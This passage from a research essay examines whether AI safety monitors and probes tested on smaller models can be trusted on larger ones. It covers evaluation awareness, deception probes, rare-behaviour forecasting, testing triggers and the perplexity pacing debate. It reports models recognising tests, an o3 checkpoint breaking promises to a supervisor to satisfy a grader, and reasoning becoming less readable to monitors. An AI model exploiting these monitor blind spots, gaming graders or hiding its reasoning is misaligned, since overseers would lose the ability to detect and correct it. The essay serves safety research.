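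The number of seeds matters as much as the spacing between model sizes, because a gradual change in the average can hide individual runs that switch completely. At a size where half of all runs have switched, there is a 6% chance that five seeds will all give the same result, and a 0.2% chance that ten will. Detecting rarer outcomes takes more runs. If one run in ten has switched, a sample of ten seeds will include no switched runs 35% of the time, and a sample of thirty will include none 4% of the time. Estimating the share of switched runs to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs at that size.

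A minimal study would therefore train about ten sizes with ten seeds each, on the same data. The probe studies of language models described here fall well short of this. Wu and Wei used seven sizes but only one trained model per size; their three seeds were for the probes. Ten seeds per size would also supply the missing baseline for similarity scores and matched features, because they would give 45 pairs of models at each size to compare with pairs of different sizes. The Pythia models studied by Baherwani and colleagues include ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters, so a small version of that comparison would not require training any new language models.

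## Can monitors tested on smaller models be trusted on larger ones?

An AI company about to release its largest model usually has one training run, bigger or longer than any before it, rather than ten seeds at each of ten sizes. It also has monitors developed on earlier models. A monitor checks a model for unwanted behaviour. It may be a probe that reads the model's internal activity, or a second program that reads its outputs and written reasoning. In this section, capacity means parameter count, though some of the evidence compares stages of training at a fixed size.

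### Three ways to miss

Suppose a probe has to catch a coding model cheating on its tasks. It looks for one feature, the presence of an automatic grader, which the small model represents whenever it cheats. Let $a$ be the share of cheating that is of a kind the testers had examples of, $s$ the chance that the probe raises an alarm at cheating of that kind, and $f$ the chance that it raises an alarm at anything else. The share of cheating it catches is

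$$C = a\,s + (1-a)\,f.$$

On the small model, $a = 1$, $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.01$, so the probe catches 95%. That figure can fall in three ways on a larger model.

| What is different in the larger model | $a$ | $s$ | Caught | Would repeating the old test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It cheats in the same situations but relies on another feature | 1 | 0.01 | 1% | yes |
| It also cheats in new situations, because of a feature nothing reads | 0.6 | 0.95 | 57% | no |
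| This run came out differently from the run tested | 1 | 0.95 or 0.01 | 95% or 1% | only on this run |

Added capacity can in theory make a system replace one feature with another, as when the archivist, given a little more capacity, stopped tracking dates and started checking for forgery. The clearest example in trained networks is modular addition with scarce data, where mid-sized networks lost a rule that the narrowest had partly learned. But replacement is rare among the systems studied so far. Reverse water-filling, linear autoencoders and the quantisation model all keep their old features as capacity grows. In the simulated retina, cells kept responding but to a narrower range of signals, a milder problem that may be more common. A monitor that read those cells would lose some sensitivity without failing completely.

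The second failure is more likely than the first, because the same systems all gain features as they grow. The third is plausible because in the grammar experiments, most six-layer networks learned the right rule, but a few learned the wrong one from the same data.

Repeating the old test on the new model therefore deals with two of the three failures, as long as the testers can still produce labelled examples. It does nothing about new kinds of cheating, because the old examples don't include any.

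### Awareness of being tested

Safety researchers want to monitor evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It can also make tests of other monitors unreliable, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues studied 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that evaluation awareness grows predictably, as a power of model size. They left out the Qwen family, whose results looked anomalous, saying its training data might have included benchmark questions.

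*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) put Qwen back into the analysis and found no such trend. Manek built a probe for each layer from 203 pairs of prompts, then scored it on 200 descriptions of testing and 200 of deployment. The table gives the best layer's AUROC, that layer's position from 0 (the start of the network) to 1 (the end), and how often the model itself correctly identified the kind of prompt when asked.

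| Model | Best probe score | Position of best layer | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.770 |
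| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.507 |

With 400 prompts, each probe score has a margin of error of about 0.05, so some of the variation among the Qwen models could be chance. The fall in Gemma is too large to be chance. Two checks for memorised test questions found nothing, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen. Manek also objects that the earlier study had only one or two sizes in most families, but it had five sizes of Gemma 3, so the disagreement may come partly from differences in model generation and choice of test.

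The best layer moves from the end of the network to the beginning, which looks like the kind of reorganisation that would break a monitor. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the testing context more abstractly and therefore earlier. A simpler explanation for the 14-billion-parameter model is that its best probe detects which words the prompt contains. The model has 48 layers, so a position of 0.02 is the first layer, and the probe reads each layer's input before the attention step. At that point the model has only looked up a vector for each token and hasn't combined any of them, so the probe can't be detecting a conclusion that the model has reached.

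So the result is weak evidence that the model's own awareness moved, but good evidence against assuming that the best layer in a large model will be at the same relative position as in a small one. We can't tell from the location of the peak how much worse a monitor would do at the old position, because that depends on how well the late layers still score.

System cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models, suggest that more of this kind of awareness goes unstated in recent models' writing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish environments that were easier to cheat in from those that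 were harder, and the distinction grew during training. When Anthropic pushed the model's internal activity against its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the model was using that representation.

These findings are about particular models and stages of training. Successive releases differ in data and methods as well as size, so we can't use their system cards to isolate how results change with capacity, which is where the open-weight studies conflict.

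### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues also measured how such a feature gained influence during a single training run. In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts. The model can learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as both lead to the same behaviour, behaviour alone can't show which one the model has learned.

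The researchers therefore took two copies of a model and trained each further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader and users preferred opposite styles of code. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model is sensitive to what it believes the grader rewards. When Højmark and colleagues tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it correctly identified that party.

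They applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. In one test, the model must choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

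The grader's preference had a modest effect early in the run and determined the outcome in most cases by the end. A tester who used only models that believed graders reward honesty would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and concluded that training was making the model more honest.

On average, the shift seems to have been gradual. Across 14 coding evaluations and three features of coding style, the model sided with the grader increasingly from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the balance between other parties, such as users and company leadership, changed comparatively little. But the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and an average of 14 curves can look smooth even if some of them contain sudden steps. The promise-breaking figures come from only two checkpoints, so they can't show whether that change was gradual or sudden. There was also only one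 o3 run, so we can't tell how much the outcome depends on the seed.

This matters for monitoring because passing a test at one stage of training was weak evidence about the same model at the next stage. It isn't evidence about capacity, since the model's size never changed.

### Moving a deception probe to a larger model

A developer can't usually copy a probe from a small model to a large one, because the probe has one weight for each dimension of the activity it reads and the large model has more dimensions. The developer can reuse the method for training the probe, but has to apply it again with new labelled examples.

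This approach has worked well for detecting false statements. Wu and Wei's probes improved along a smooth curve in seven Qwen models, and extending the curve to 700 billion parameters predicts an AUROC of about 0.96. But a monitor that runs all day has to keep its false alarms low, and at that AUROC it could still miss much of the deception. Suppose the probe's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for honest transcripts and one for deceptive ones, and the alarm goes off for 1% of the honest ones. The probe would then catch 15% of the deceptive transcripts at an AUROC of 0.82, 45% at 0.94, and 56% at 0.96. If 100 transcripts in a million are deceptive, the best of these monitors would catch 56 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

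A probe that detects false statements may also not be enough to detect deception. A model can repeat a mistake without deceiving anyone, and it can mislead using only true statements. Researchers can write thousands of false sentences, but they have few examples of genuine deception by the large model. They can instruct a model to lie and label the results, but a probe fitted to those examples may still miss a model that deceives without instructions, if the two kinds of deception involve different features.

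In Marks and Tegmark's plots of Llama-2, the main directions for different kinds of comparison agreed only in the largest model. Even for truth, a method that relied on a single direction could therefore fail on the smaller models and work on the largest. Nothing rules out a method for detecting deception that works on small models and fails on large ones, so a good result on a small model is a reason to try the method on a large one, but not to trust it there.

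### Behaviours too rare for a test

Some unwanted behaviours are so rare that a test of ordinary size will contain none. If 3,000 transcripts are all harmless, a tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 is harmful. A service that handles a million requests could still produce 1,000 harmful responses every day. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that recent work imitating real deployment conversations is realistic but still has too few samples to measure very rare behaviour.

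In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues forecast failures that may be too rare to appear in testing. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it will produce a given behaviour, rather than counting failures. Even a tiny probability can be measured, because a language model assigns a probability to any given response, whether or not it ever produces it. They then look at how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

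As a simplified example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million prompts will have a one-in-100 chance, even though a test of 10,000 prompts would almost certainly have recorded no failures. Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they tested.

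This method extrapolates to a larger number of prompts on the same model. It assumes that the untested prompts resemble the tested ones. A behaviour that depends on an unusual phrase absent from the sample wouldn't affect the pattern. A larger model has its own elicitation probabilities, which the tester has to measure separately.

Developers also need examples of a rare behaviour to train a monitor for it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing transcripts that contain a chosen behaviour but are otherwise typical of a model. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until it has collected genuine examples and then trains a copy of the model on them. This baseline requires more sampling when the behaviour is rarer.

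### When to test again

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks describing when they will test their models and how they will respond to the results. According to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, developers use these frameworks to specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerably dangerous without safeguards, such as helping people with basic training build biological weapons.

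Early versions of AI companies' safety frameworks set explicit intervals between tests. OpenAI's December 2023 framework called for new evaluations whenever effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 version used a fourfold increase or six months of such progress. All three companies have since revised their frameworks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves developers to define their own trigger points, which can depend on time, training compute, stage of development or how people can use the model.

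If developers increase parameters and training data in equal proportion, compute grows as the square of the parameter count. To compare these distances with the model sizes in the experiments, we can therefore convert the triggers from compute to parameters as follows.

| Increase in effective compute | Increase in parameters |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 2 times |
| 6 times | 2.4 times |

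The fourfold rule spaces tests about as closely as the sizes in most model families. The Qwen models in Manek's study grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters in two steps, by factors of 2.3 and 2, and the best layer for the probe moved at both. A developer who followed the rule would have tested at roughly those points and noticed the moves. But Gu and colleagues' theory predicts that some changes happen over much smaller increases in size. A model of 70 million parameters would need only 10% more to go from learning none of a set of invented biographies to learning all of them, which is too sudden for any testing trigger to catch partway.

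Whether a feature appeared gradually or abruptly between two tests matters little for a monitor, provided that the second test covers the feature and takes place before anyone relies on the monitor. Testing more often helps with the timing but doesn't ensure that the tests cover the feature. If testers work from a list of capabilities fixed in advance, even weekly tests could miss a feature that nobody had thought of. Testing a model's capabilities also doesn't show whether the monitors still work on it, so the monitors need a separate check whenever the capabilities are tested.

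Training can change a model without changing its size. The o3 checkpoints all had the same number of parameters, so a rule that requires new tests only when size increases would miss any shift between them. A rule based on months of fine-tuning would catch such a shift only if the run lasted long enough, and a model can undergo a great deal of reinforcement learning in a few months. A sensible rule would also require a test after a set amount of reinforcement learning.

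### The perplexity debate

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed a related question, whether the whole industry could use one number to decide when to stop and check. They considered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 2 is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The logarithm of perplexity is the usual loss, which companies measure after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

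On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) published OpenAI's own measurements and argued that progress in prediction underlies most advances in AI. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on a private collection of OpenAI's code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. The Rupture Brief also reports a 30 November essay in which OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September and that this had hurt its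 competitive position, but named no outside verifier.

Pachocki, who proposes the measure, expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Failing to test for them would be the second kind of monitor failure.

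Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool, and raised three drawbacks to using it as a limit. According to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), the drawbacks are that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds, that developers can shift the number by changing how they train models or format the test, and that a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models illustrate the first drawback.

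| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but ranks third in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models would keep improving under a cap on loss. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, a linear formula based on loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in a broad capability index. At a fixed loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the result also holds for closed models, which Ivanov isn't sure of,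 a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

Loss per token is hard to compare between companies because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models both have a loss of 1.2 nats per word, but one uses 1.2 tokens per word and the other 1.5, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8 nats. Measuring loss per word or per character would solve this, and a shared set of test documents would solve the problem of each company testing on its own code. Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They still favour a limit, with a reasonable third party judging compliance, because it would slow development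 somewhat and companies could improve the standard later.

### Can a smooth number reveal a new feature?

Loss is a poor detector of changes in what a model tracks, whether or not it is useful for pacing. It didn't jump when the fine scheme replaced the coarse one. Two of Gu and colleagues' models had almost the same loss on web text, though only one had learned many of the biographies. Under the quantisation model, a new skill lowers the loss slightly, but the skill can't be identified from the loss alone.

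Loss can even improve while answers get worse. Suppose a model gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right and always gives its answer a probability of 0.6. Its average loss is 0.55. A second model gets only 80% right but always gives its answer a probability of 0.8, so its average loss is 0.50. The second model has a lower loss but makes twice as many mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that greater confidence has to come with enough extra accuracy before perplexity will favour the more accurate model.

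Perplexity can't distinguish the two o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues studied. Companies measure it on the pretrained model, and both checkpoints came from the same reinforcement-learning run, so they share a single score. Yet the later checkpoint was far more responsive to its prediction of what the grader would favor.

A kink in the loss curve is not a reliable warning of a switch between schemes. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's curve and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. But the curve plots loss against release date, so the kink could appear because OpenAI began to train larger or more efficient models faster, with no change in how loss depends on capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As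 Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and thinks this possible but unlikely. To look for a switch, researchers would need the loss of many models trained in the same way at closely spaced sizes. Even then, a switch between schemes that improve at equal rates would produce no kink.

Breaking the loss down by subject would help more. Gu and colleagues could tell that a model had learned the biographies from its loss on biographical text, even when its loss on web text hardly changed. A company could track its model's loss on thousands of narrow collections of documents, such as discussions of how AI graders work, and investigate any sudden drop. This would find features that help predict text in a collection the company had thought to include, but it would miss anything that only reinforcement learning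 teaches.

### Looking inside

If neither lists of capabilities nor overall loss can reveal an unexpected feature, the remaining option is to examine the model's internal activity without deciding in advance what to look for. Anthropic's interpretability team reported its progress on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey (2026) explains there that the team has moved away from trying to fully understand a network's mechanisms and towards work that can help safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

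One of Lindsey's reasons is that monitors that read a model's written reasoning may be becoming less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor of this kind can work perfectly on an older model and then have less to read on a newer one. This can happen even if the newer model still tracks all the same features, because some of them may no longer appear in its written reasoning.

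Tools that translate internal activity into ordinary language seem the best hope for catching unlisted features, since they can describe features nobody has built a probe for. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also have to pass the same test as any other monitor, because a translator trained on one model's activity may describe a new feature in terms of the most similar old one, and that description would read as fluently as a correct one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability, and warns that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand may widen as models grow.

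### How far to trust a trend

There is a reasonable case for extrapolating anyway. Many quantities measured across model sizes change gradually, including the accuracy of truth probes, the recall of facts and the tendency to give way when users object. Developers routinely forecast a large model's loss from smaller ones. Where a curve has been smooth over a hundredfold range of sizes, as it was for truth probes in Qwen, it would be odd to expect a collapse at the next doubling. Someone also has to decide whether to train the next model before it exists, so refusing to extrapolate wouldn't remove the uncertainty.

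The case for trusting a monitor on a larger model is strongest when it tracks a known feature, the models are from one family and trained in the same way, and the difference in size is small. It weakens as any of those conditions changes. Evaluation awareness rose with size in one study and fell in Gemma 2. Extending OpenAI's loss trend from 2025 into 2026 would have given a rate that was wrong by a factor of seven. The best score on a broad capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. These last two examples are trends over time rather than model size, and they changed because developers changed what they were doing. A curve fitted to earlier models could not have accounted for that.

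A forecast can still be useful when it is wrong. Before training a larger model, a developer could write down the score they expect from each monitor, with a margin based on past errors. Wu and Wei's curve never missed a measured score by more than 0.012, so a truth probe that scored 0.05 below its prediction would be a clear sign that something in the model or its training had changed, and a reason to hold the release until someone found out what. This requires almost no work beyond tests the developer should already be running. It can catch a replaced feature or a training run that came out differently, but not a new feature that no monitor reads, because there would be no score to compare with a prediction.
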